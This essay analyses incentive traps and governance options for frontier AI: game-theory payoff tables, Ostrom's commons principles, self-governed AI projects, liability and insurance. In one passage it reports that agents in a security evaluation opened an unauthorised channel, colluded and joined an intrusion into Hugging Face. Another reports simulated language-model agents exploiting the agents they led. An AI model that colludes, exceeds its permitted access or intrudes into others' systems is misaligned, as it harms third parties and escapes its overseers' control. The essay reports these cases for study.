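# Decentralised governance of AI and other high-stakes technologies: incentive traps, coordination and central control

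## What an incentive trap is and what it means to govern without a centre

Decentralised governance is oversight by several bodies or actors, none of which can overrule all the others. It applies to states that own nuclear weapons, fishing fleets that share a sea and, for the most part, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). When actors make separate decisions about a dangerous technology, each may gain by taking slightly less care than the rest, while much of the resulting danger falls on others. They all end up taking less care than they would like, largely regardless of their character.

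An incentive trap is a situation in which each actor's best choice, given what the others do, leaves all of them worse off than another outcome they could reach together. For example, a company that expects its rivals to rush their products may have no better option than to rush its own, even if it fully understands the danger. This differs from recklessness, in which a company rushes because it misjudges the danger and better information might prevent the mistake.

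In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and some situations have more than one.

### Two developers and the price of rushing

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, are each preparing a new model. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each company can be careful, testing its model at length and holding it back if the tests go badly, or it can rush. The invented numbers below show how well each company does overall, counting its profit, its standing and its share of the risk of an accident. A's result is listed first.

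| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A gets 1 more by rushing in either case, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. B faces the same numbers, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

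This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so promises fail unless the payoffs change. Even if A fully believes B's promise to be careful, A still does better by rushing, because it gets 4 instead of 3. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) called the effect of a choice on the chooser's own payoff the internality, and its effect on the other party's payoff the externality. Here rushing raises a developer's own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 3 (from 3 to 0, or from 4 to 1). In a prisoner's dilemma the two effects have opposite signs and the externality is larger.

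Suppose a developer that rushes damages its reputation with customers, staff and journalists, but only when its rival was careful. This damage lowers its payoff by 2. The condition is plausible enough, since people often judge a company by comparison, and if everybody rushes nobody stands out. The lone rusher's payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
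|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A still gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. The game has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so the problem is whether each can be confident that the others will.

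A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. Call that probability p. Care earns A 3p on average, and rushing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so care is better when p is above one half. If the penalty on the lone rusher is c instead of 2, the threshold is 1/c. With a penalty of 1 or less, no amount of trust makes care the better choice, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty of 10, care is better whenever the chance that the rival will be careful is above one in ten. But no penalty of this kind brings the threshold down to zero, so a developer that is sure its rival will rush will still rush. The imperfect incentive therefore leaves the trap in place but makes coordination worthwhile. Coordination here means that actors make their choices depend on one another's, by agreement, convention or signal, to reach an outcome none could reach alone. A believable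 promise to be careful, which was useless without the incentive, can now move both companies from 1 to 3.

Finally, charge 2 for all rushing, whatever the rival did.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

With the charge in place, care yields 3 against a careful rival, while rushing yields 2. Against a rusher, care yields 0 and rushing yields −1. Care is therefore better whatever the rival does, so mutual care is the only equilibrium and nobody ends up paying the charge. Any charge above 1 would have the same effect. For removing the trap, who a penalty applies to matters more than its size. A charge of 1.5 on everyone who rushes removes it, but a penalty of 100 that only a lone rusher pays leaves mutual rushing as an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

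A flat charge requires someone to judge rushing against a fixed standard rather than against a rival's conduct, even when every developer is rushing. If inspectors catch only a fraction d of the rushing, the expected charge is 2d, and care is the better choice whatever a rival does only when they catch more than half. Which set of payoffs resembles the real position of AI developers is disputed, and formal models of the AI race are attempts to answer that question.

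### From two actors to many

Most of the thinking about these traps concerned larger groups, such as taxpayers, herders, drivers and union members. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of large groups need a private reason, or someone to compel them, before they will act on a common interest. Economists had long assumed that people who shared an interest would tend to act on it anyway. The temptation is to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint or effort without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates this with air pollution, where one person's decision to pollute less makes too small a difference for anyone, including that person, to notice.

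Extending the two-developer game to more developers shows why their number matters. Suppose each of eleven developers receives 0.3 for every other developer that is careful, plus 1 if it rushes. The payoffs in the extreme cases are the same as before: 3 each if all are careful, 1 each if all rush, 4 for a lone rusher and 0 for a lone careful developer. A developer still gives up 1 by being careful, but this now adds only 0.3 to each rival's payoff. With 1,001 developers and the same payoffs in those cases, it would add only 0.003.

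Olson exempted small groups from the argument, and frontier AI may qualify because it has only a handful of leading companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a group has only two members and they can decide between them whether to act together, there is no free riding unless one of them is in effect an altruist, because a refusal by either ends the deal. It is much less obvious how far this applies to five or ten companies that cannot see inside one another's laboratories.

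Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the problem its best-known image: a pasture open to all, where each herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. Pollution has the same form in reverse, because the factory owner on the riverbank saves the full cost of treating his waste and the whole river valley bears the filth. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", a rule that people accept because it will bind the others as well as themselves. (Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, later answered him with cases of communities that managed shared resources by rules of their own.)

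Ice hockey shows that people can want such coercion. Schelling began with a 1969 report in *Newsweek*, published after a stick gravely injured the head of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player thought it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. According to a Taipei Times column (2005) that retold the puzzle, players left to themselves skated without helmets but almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling also noticed that a rule can change payoffs merely by existing. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing the helmet his league requires. Similarly, running a safety test might not make a developer look timid if every developer had to run it.

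Schelling's more lasting contribution, at least for the governance of technology, was to ask how many actors must cooperate before they do better than if nobody cooperated. He called this number k, the size of the smallest viable coalition. In the game with eleven developers, k is five. Five careful developers get 1.2 each, slightly more than the 1 they would get if all eleven rushed. The six outsiders get 2.5 each, which gives the coalition's members reason to resent them as free riders. Any member could also raise its own payoff from 1.2 to 2.2 by leaving, so the five need some way to hold one another to the agreement.

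The result changes when we add the reputational penalty, which grows from 0 when all the others rush to 2 when all the others are careful. Five careful developers still gain and are still tempted to leave. But once six are careful, a seventh does better by joining them (1.8 against 1.6), and so does every company after it. A coalition therefore needs discipline only until it reaches this tipping point, after which it grows without any. Schelling drew his main distinction here, between good outcomes that hold by themselves once people reach them, or even confidently expect them, and good outcomes that are not equilibria at all. Communication may be enough for the first kind, but the second needs enforcement for as long as anyone wants to keep it.

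He also warned that the temptation to stay outside a coalition can grow as the coalition grows. In the game with eleven developers, the temptation stays at 1 if there is no reputational penalty and shrinks as the coalition grows if there is one. In whaling, when other ships hold back, more whales are left for a captain who doesn't. If a technological lead works the same way, each new member makes an agreement among developers more valuable but also harder to keep.

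Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, popularised the idea as "multipolar traps" and treated arms races, overfarmed lakes, academic publishing and cheap labour as examples of one pattern. In each, people competing for one thing can gain an advantage by sacrificing some other value, and those who refuse lose ground to those who accept. A careful developer in the payoff tables earns 0 and is still there for the next round, whereas Alexander's careful competitors go out of business, so the field gradually fills with careless ones. He thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination hold this process in check, but he feared that technology would weaken the first three.

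Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) distinguishes bad equilibria from two other causes of failure: decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, and people with relevant knowledge who cannot credibly pass it on to decision-makers. All three can look alike from outside. A developer might underinvest in safety because it is in a trap, because its executives bear too little of the loss, or because its engineers cannot convince the executives. An agreement among rivals would help with only the first of these.

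### Three ways out

Schelling describes three ways people deal with inefficient equilibria. They can change the payoffs, as the flat charge does. They can make credible promises to take care only if the other side does. If both developers could bind themselves this way, neither could exploit the other, and they would be choosing between 3 each and 1 each. Or they can hand the decision to one body, which compares all the outcomes in the table and picks the one with the highest total payoff.

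In practice these approaches overlap. Someone has to collect a charge, a promise may need a court to enforce it, and a central body usually works by changing payoffs. Repeated dealings blur the distinctions further, because companies that expect to meet again can punish a breach later. A payoff table for a single round doesn't show this.

Handing over the decision also has a weakness that the tables don't show, because the body that takes it has its own incentives. Alexander made a strong case for a single ruler, arguing that a monarch who has already won every competition has no rival to fear and so no reason to sacrifice anything to compete. But he also warned of tyranny and doubted that such a state could compete with unconstrained foreign ones. The premise that the monarch is free of competition also looks doubtful, since a monarch needs generals and officials and has to keep competing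 for their loyalty.

Governments can also fall into a trap with one another. An essay on the legal affairs site Just Security, written before the European Union had adopted its AI Act, described most states as more wary of regulating AI too much than too little, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Two governments choosing between strict and lax rules may then face the same prisoner's dilemma as two developers choosing between care and haste. The essay's summary was that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using that leverage, while those with the least leverage have the most interest. That was a judgement about a particular moment, and some of the laws then awaited now exist, but the incentives it describes do not depend on when it was written.

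When a group escapes a trap, the result can be bad for everyone else. Schelling noted that the people struggling to organise themselves might be racketeers enforcing silence or firms building a monopoly. Coordination that benefits a group's members at the expense of everyone else is called collusion, and AI agents can now do it too. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recounts how some 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, which should have worked in isolation, found an unauthorised channel in July 2026 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had divided up the work and developed shared conventions with no one in charge. Rival companies face a practical difficulty because a pact to slow down for safety can look much the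 same on paper as a pact to keep out competitors.

### A scale from dispersed to central control

Centralised governance is oversight in which one body has the final say over all the actors concerned. At the other end of the scale, each developer answers only to its customers and investors. Slightly closer to the middle, rivals bind one another by agreement. Polycentric governance lies in the middle region. It is a form of decentralised governance in which overlapping centres of decision take account of one another under shared rules. For example, a national standards body, several state legislatures and a group of insurers might all set conditions for the same developer, each accepting the others' test results and none able to overrule all the rest.

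One position on the scale rarely describes a whole system, because oversight consists of separate jobs. For the charge of 2 to work, someone has to define rushing, someone has to find out who rushed, and someone has to collect the charge, and these can be different parties. In an ordinary commercial contract, the parties write the terms and monitor each other, and a state court enforces the result, so rule-making is dispersed and punishment is central. Under a safety law with private auditors, by contrast, one legislature makes the rules and many firms monitor compliance. Arguments about whether AI needs "central control" often go wrong because one side means rule-making and the other means punishment.

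Monitoring may be the hardest of these jobs in governing AI. A referee and spectators can see who is wearing a helmet, but it is mainly a company's own staff who can see whether it cut short its safety tests. Schelling thought that discipline would usually depend on whether an overseer can observe individual choices or only their combined effect, and that some choices leave no evidence that even an honest actor could show. A developer that was careful but cannot prove it gains no credit in the reputational game, and its rival has no grounds to trust that it was careful, though mutual care depends on that trust.

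Someone also has to decide who does each of the three jobs. Törnberg uses Ostrom's distinction between constitutional rules, which settle who holds authority; collective-choice rules, which settle how a group makes decisions; and operational rules, which govern everyday conduct. He also warns of capture, the control of an overseer by those it should oversee, and recommends open records, independent appeals and separating functions whose incentives conflict. He wrote about populations of AI agents, not companies, and offers his principles as hypotheses for experiment. But the warning about capture is older than AI and applies at every point on the scale. A single regulator can be captured, and although several are harder to win over all at once, a developer may need to win over only the weakest if it can choose which one it answers to.

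Five views of who should oversee powerful technologies start from this common ground. Defenders of self-governance want many overlapping bodies, with rules made close to the people who must live by them. Others would let developers decide for themselves, but use liability, insurance, audits and reputation to make rushing less attractive. A third group favours agreements among rivals, because they think each would hold back if it could be sure the others would too. Supporters of a central authority doubt that any of these approaches would survive real competitive pressure, and want one body to have the final say. The fifth group opposes a central authority and would keep power dispersed, because they consider such a body more dangerous than the incentive trap.

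## The case for self-governance by many overlapping bodies

Around 1960, a typical American metropolitan area had no government of its own. Counties, cities, special districts, and state and federal agencies each governed part of it. Many scholars called this "organized chaos" and wanted to replace it with a single dominant centre, sometimes called "Gargantua". In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) doubted that the arrangement was chaotic. They called such an area polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres. In their view, only investigation could show whether these centres got in one another's way or worked as a system. The centres work as a system to the extent that they take one another into account, make contracts, cooperate, and turn to some central mechanism for disputes they cannot settle themselves.

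Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, helped test the idea on police departments in the 1970s. She and her colleagues compared large departments with small ones that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere. They found no case in which the large department did better across their measures. But police work was more efficient where a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories to many departments. The best size therefore depended on the task.

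She then turned to shared natural resources. Many readers of Hardin's essay on the open pasture had concluded that the only remedies were private ownership and government control. Ostrom objected that the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are stuck because the police keep them apart. Herders can meet, complain and rewrite their rules, which changes the game. She wanted to know why some groups manage this and others fail.

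Ostrom's team at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies and coded 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers in detail. Farmer-run irrigation systems were more likely to perform well than government-run ones. Game theory's prediction that people would overuse a shared resource largely held in one setting, where they didn't know one another and couldn't communicate. Ostrom had hoped to identify the particular rules that led to success, but what worked in one place failed in another. The cases contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do with it. She therefore looked for more general features that lasting arrangements shared, and set out eight, which she called design principles, in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

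### A Swiss pasture and the eight principles

One of the book's cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais whose residents have shared alpine pastures for about five centuries. A 1517 rule forbids any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes mostly from private land, so a family cannot easily raise its limit. The villagers divide the summer's cheese by the number of cows each family sent, so the cows have to be counted anyway. A local official fines owners who exceed their limit and keeps half of each fine. The cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules and elect their officials.

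Each of Ostrom's principles addresses a way in which an arrangement like this could unravel.

1. Clear boundaries define both the resource and the people who may use it. Without them, outsiders take whatever the members save. A Törbel law of 1483 denied rights in the common pasture to foreigners who bought land in the village.
2. Rules fit local conditions, and members contribute in proportion to what they receive. Someone who pays more than he gains has a reason to stop paying. In Törbel, owners with more cows do more of the maintenance work.
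3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. Otherwise the rules go out of date, and the people who notice cannot correct them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they are either users themselves or answerable to them. A herder who can't tell whether his neighbours are cheating has little reason to hold back.
5. Sanctions start low and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. With no penalty, honest members look foolish, but a harsh penalty for one mistake can drive a willing member away.
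6. Members can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply. People disagree in good faith about what a rule means, and an unresolved disagreement can look like cheating.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. If it doesn't, anyone who dislikes a decision can ask an official to overturn it.
8. Where a resource belongs to a larger system, its governance has several nested layers. Villages that share water fairly among their own farmers may still be in a trap with the villages downstream.

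Most of the principles help build the confidence that an assurance game depends on, and sanctions also change the payoffs directly. Ostrom's team found no group that punished a breach by ending cooperation for good, although theorists of repeated games often assume that players do this.

### Testing the principles on 91 studies

Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that bore on the principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from abstract arguments about the principles.

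The reviewers also coded 77 cases by whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and by whether each principle was present. They left a blank where the original author didn't say or was unclear, so the number of cases per principle ranges from 22 to 63. They split three of the principles in two. The table rearranges their counts to show how many cases succeeded with each principle and without it.

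| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
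| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government recognises the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Accountable monitors have the strongest association with success. Nesting has the weakest, and was the only condition that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. This is a problem for applying the principles to a global technology, because nesting is meant to extend local arrangements to a larger scale.

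Two forests in the Middle Hills of Nepal show why accountability to local users might matter. In Jylachitti, users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. But the Dhulikhel municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, and few people obeyed. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the guards' accountability from that of the ban.

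The same difficulty affects the whole table. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble. Success could also make some conditions easier to meet, since a community with a healthy fishery can afford monitors and meetings. The reviewers relied on the original researchers' judgements of what had succeeded, and they worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments. These problems don't erase a pattern of 27 out of 28 against 2 out of 10, but they are a reason to read the principles as making success more likely rather than certain, as the reviewers themselves preferred to do. The reviewers also accepted that the list was incomplete. For example, several studies found that cooperation weakened when a community gained access to outside markets.

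### What many centres offer, and what they must share

Defenders of polycentric governance claim three main advantages. The first is local knowledge. The villagers of Dhulikhel, for example, could have told the municipality that nobody would obey a ban on collecting twigs. The second is that many bodies can try different rules at once, which limits the damage from a bad rule and lets others copy a good one. The third, from the Ostroms' work on cities, is that dissatisfied residents can move, and a small town can hire a larger producer to supply a service and change the contract if the service is poor.

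The third advantage, resistance to capture, is less certain, because small bodies can be easy to capture. Cox and colleagues discuss critics who worry that participation exists only on paper while powerful locals or outside officials make the decisions. Spreading authority among many bodies probably protects against capture only where the bodies overlap, so that people outside a captured body can still investigate, object or offer an alternative.

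This overlap depends on shared rules. When water producers on the Californian coast pumped so much groundwater that the sea began to seep into their basin, they met monthly in a private association and faced one another in court. They also went to the legislature and then the voters to create a special district to replenish the basin. In northern New Mexico, communities that run their own irrigation channels, called acequias, still divide water under agreements reached in territorial courts more than a century ago. At Chilika Lake in India, by contrast, traditional fishers and newcomers had no workable way to settle who could fish, and in 1999 the conflict ended with four people being shot. Self-governing groups rarely do without the state altogether, but use it as a court of appeal and a source of legal authority while they keep the daily decisions.

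Having many authorities is therefore not enough to make a polycentric system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes the European Union, China, American states and dozens of countries as building incompatible AI rules. By the 1961 test, these authorities form a system only to the extent that they take account of one another, for example by accepting one another's safety tests or agreeing who investigates an accident that crosses borders.

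### The eight principles applied to frontier AI

The nearest equivalent in AI to a shared pasture is the public's safety from AI accidents, which each developer reduces a little when it rushes. AI also has few actors, a condition that favours cooperation but isn't on Ostrom's list. Their leaders could all meet in one room, unlike the members of most fishing fleets. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, industry developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models of 2024, and only a small number of firms had the capital and infrastructure to build frontier systems.

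The boundaries are much less clear than this suggests. Today's frontier developers are easy to list, but a company with enough money and chips can join them without asking permission. A boundary around developers also leaves out most of the people at risk. Ostrom's boundaries work partly because they make the people who use a resource bear the consequences of how they use it. If Törbel's farmers had overgrazed their pasture, their own cows would have gone hungry. An AI accident could harm millions of people who have no say in the developers' decisions, and the developers would bear only part of the harm.

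Developers could probably write rules that fit local conditions, since they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Sharing the burdens in proportion to the benefits would be harder, because a delay most hurts a company that is about to take the lead and may help the companies behind it.

The principle of collective choice requires that people affected by rules have a say in them. A club of developers could easily give every member a vote, but if the public also counts as affected, the club falls far short of the principle, however fair its voting rules are.

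Monitoring AI developers looks expensive. The chips that train large models are comparatively easy to detect and count, but counting them doesn't show whether a company took a worrying test result seriously. Törbel's farmers already had a count of their cows because they used it to divide the cheese, whereas selling AI produces no similar record of skipped tests. It also matters whom the monitors answer to, because evaluators hired by developers are accountable to those developers, while the people with the most reason to want an honest answer are outside the companies.

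Rival developers have almost no graduated sanctions to use against each other. They can criticise a member of their group or expel it, but expulsion removes a careless company from the group that was monitoring it. It is also doubtful that they could resolve conflicts easily. Courts can hear a contract dispute, but two laboratories that disagree about whether a model is safe to release may need an answer within days from someone who understands the tests.

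Recognition of the right to organise depends partly on governments. A competition authority may treat a pact to slow down as a cartel, and a government that sees AI as a source of military power may not let its companies keep the pact. As for nested layers, AI already has company policies, industry standards, and state, national and international rules, but much of the connection between them is missing.

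Better institutions could repair several of these weaknesses. Developers could pay for joint inspections, agree on escalating fines and appoint arbitrators in advance. But no improvement to a developers' club would reduce the share of the harm that outsiders bear, so self-governance by developers alone looks inadequate even if it works as designed. Some of Ostrom's critics think her successful groups had something more basic in common, which is that their members were vulnerable to one another. AI developers are somewhat vulnerable in this way, because a disaster at one company could turn customers and legislators against them all. This gives them a reason to police one another, but only against accidents that would embarrass the whole industry.

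### AI projects that govern themselves

People have already built AI collectively. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys arrangements in which a defined community shares data, computing power, models, evaluation tools or energy under its own rules. It sorts them into ten types, including data cooperatives, public computing facilities and groups of hospitals that train a shared model without pooling patients' records. Its clearest example of a collaboratively built model is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. An open scientific collaboration trained BLOOM on a publicly funded supercomputer, released it under a licence that restricts harmful uses, and reported its carbon footprint.

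Garrido-Merchán then scores the field against Ostrom's eight principles. Graduated sanctions are among the weakest areas, because most communities can do little about free riders except exclude them. He also argues that a project that shares only one resource is fragile. For example, a model may be free to download while a single company controls the data and chips behind it, so that company keeps most of the power. The scores are his own judgement, and he presents them as an overview of the field rather than a measurement.

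*Governing the Ungovernable*, a research diary by Lozano Paredes (2025), compares three communities with very different constitutions. Prime Intellect, which pools computing power from contributors around the world, writes rules into software and gives votes to holders of its digital tokens. EleutherAI began as a chat server where volunteers reproduced advanced language models in public, without formal membership. Hugging Face combines company policy with moderation by its users. Lozano Paredes hopes that such communities can complement state regulation or even replace some of it, but concedes that they aren't solving the governance problem.

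These projects are good evidence that strangers can build and maintain AI together. They are much weaker evidence about the incentive trap, because their members mostly want to share something useful, while escaping the trap requires frontier developers to be willing to give up a lead. By helping more people build capable models, the projects may also increase the number of actors who would have to cooperate. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles at a smaller scale, as rules for keeping a company's human and AI agents working towards its goals. Its argument is theoretical too.

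### Whether members can discipline the centre by leaving

If people can leave a badly run body and join another, its leaders have a reason to treat them well. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when this threat is strong enough. In the model, m agents share a fixed cost κ, so each pays κ/m. One agent, the centre, decides for the rest, and each of the others loses ℓ by giving up control. Joining is worthwhile when the saving from sharing the cost, κ − κ/m, is at least ℓ, so the group needs at least κ/(κ − ℓ) members.

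The centre can also exploit a member by taking d from it in every round until its next chance to leave. If the member then leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises by κ/(m(m − 1)). With a shared cost of 1, losing a member costs the centre about 0.17 a round in a group of three, but less than 0.003 in a group of twenty. A larger group therefore saves its members more money, but the centre loses less when one of them leaves.

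Suppose members can leave every L rounds, the game continues after each round with probability δ, and an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α. The centre then has no incentive to exploit anyone if

αδᴸ · κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δᴸ).

The left side is the lasting harm from losing a member, and the right side is the temporary gain from exploiting one. With κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and certain detection, groups of three to seven are both worth joining and safe from exploitation. Under these assumptions, accountable government of thirty agents has to be polycentric, with at least five groups, because four groups of seven hold only 28.

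The researchers then ran five pairs of simulations, each with thirty agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. In each pair, the agents started under a single centre in one simulation and independent in the other. Every simulation lasted twenty periods of five rounds, and exploited agents always had to leave at the end of the period.

At least two groups of between three and seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but they didn't last. Groups grew, their centres exploited the members, the members left, and new groups formed. In the simulations that started with one centre, centres exploited their members 52.9% of the time after the first period. They took 104.4% of the gains from sharing costs, so the members as a group would have done better on their own. In the simulations where agents started out independent, centres exploited their members 42.2% of the time after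 the first period and took 91.9% of the gains.

The threat of members leaving did not deter centres from exploiting them, because centres could replace the members they lost. When the researchers gave 1,988 of the same decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, it chose to exploit further members in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol did so, its written explanations emphasised the prospect of finding replacements. The design made recruitment easier because agents could see the size of each group but not whether its centre had exploited anyone else, which Törbel's farmers would all have known. A public record of how each centre had behaved might therefore have changed the results considerably.

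Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present their results, from only five independent random seeds, as descriptive, and language models may not behave as companies or regulators would. Still, the simulations count against the simplest argument for many centres, that competition will keep them honest. The right to leave also protects only those who can use it, so it helps a developer whose overseer treats it badly but not a member of the public harmed by the developer's accident.

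### From villages to the planet

The most common objection to Ostrom is that her cases were small and local, and their users could usually recover from a mistake. She addressed scale in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a 2009 World Bank working paper, and in a 2010 article in *Global Environmental Change*. Ostrom thought it was a mistake to wait for a global treaty, although most economists expected countries, companies and households to free ride on one another until one bound them all. Many steps that cut emissions also bring local benefits, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air, so cities and households have reasons to begin without a treaty. Their efforts can build trust and show which policies work. She didn't think local action would be enough, and warned that polluters might move to places with laxer rules or cheat on their claimed reductions.

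This is a good answer to the objection that polycentric governance only works in villages. Cox and colleagues were more cautious because their review contained no large systems. They thought fair cost-sharing, participation, conflict resolution and nesting would plausibly help at higher levels, but doubted that communities could solve large environmental problems alone.

The answer applies only partly to AI. Every tonne of carbon that a city avoids reduces warming slightly, even if the next city does nothing. Each careful developer likewise reduces some harms from AI, such as fraud or unreliable products. Customers also reward reliability, so taking care benefits the developer itself. But if one careless developer out of ten could cause a disaster for everyone, the care of the other nine would do little to prevent it. Learning from parallel experiments also depends on mistakes being recoverable.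 A village that chooses a bad fishing rule can usually change it after a poor season, and its neighbours can learn from the mistake. The case for polycentric governance is therefore stronger for AI's recoverable harms than for an accident that nobody could reverse.

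## The case for liability, insurance, audits and reputation

Some people would let developers make their own decisions but change what those decisions cost them. A court can make a company pay for the harm it causes without knowing how to build a safe model. The company then has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions itself, and it usually knows more about its own systems than any official does.

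Supporters of this view don't need any one incentive to be perfect, because several small penalties can add up. In the two-developer game, a developer gains 1 by rushing, so a total penalty above 1 whenever it rushes removes the trap. If it expects to lose 0.4 in lawsuits, 0.3 in higher insurance premiums and 0.5 in lost staff and customers, the total is 1.2, which is enough even though no planner set it. But this works only if the penalties don't all shrink for the same reason. Secrecy could shrink all three, because insurers, customers and often courts need to know how careful a company was.

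### Liability and companies that cannot pay

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $3 billion would remove the risk. A company rich enough to pay for all the harm would take the precaution, because it would save $10 billion in expected damages. A company worth $100 billion would not, because it can't lose more than it has. Its expected damages are 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so taking the precaution would leave it $2 billion worse off.

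*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences of this limit. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court orders, and it then treats any harm larger than its assets as if it were only as large as those assets. In the example, the precaution is worth buying only if the company has more than $300 billion in assets. Even a company whose shares are worth that much might not have enough left to pay victims, since its share price would probably collapse after a disaster.

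The limit affects which projects a company takes on as well as how carefully it runs them. If no precaution existed and the release would earn $4 billion, the company would go ahead, because it expects to pay only $1 billion. Everyone else would bear the other $9 billion of expected harm. Shavell's example was an electric utility that has only a hundred million dollars to lose, and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

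The choice of legal rule can reduce the problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.8 billion and halves the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the company's expected payment from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, if courts accept the precaution as due care, the company takes it because doing so frees it from liability and saves the full $1 billion.

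A negligence rule is harder for courts to apply, however, because they must decide what due care meant for a kind of system that may have existed for only a few months. It also gives a company that meets the standard no reason to ask whether the remaining risk is too high to go ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, nevertheless favours liability based on fault. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that developers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't by itself protect them. He also says that liability alone can't ensure safety, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, agrees.

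Liability is a much stronger deterrent for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion. Courts can handle many such cases, and every developer can get some idea from each one of what the next mistake might cost.

### What compulsory insurance can repair

If a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, the law could require it to insure against that harm. Full cover for the $1 trillion disaster would cost $10 billion at a fair price. If the insurer could confirm that the company had taken the $3 billion precaution, the premium would fall to almost nothing, so the company would take the precaution. If no precaution existed, a company that expected to earn $4 billion from the release would drop the project rather than pay the $10 billion premium.

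A company wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because $9 billion of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Shavell made the same point with the example of a person who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. 70% of that person's premium would protect other people.

Compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is. The premium then doesn't depend on the company's care, so a fully insured company takes none. For example, an uninsured company would spend $0.5 billion to remove a risk with an expected payment of $1 billion, but a fully insured company would not. The premium would still discourage projects that aren't worth their risk, so the insurance would improve decisions about whether to build but reduce the care companies take when they do.

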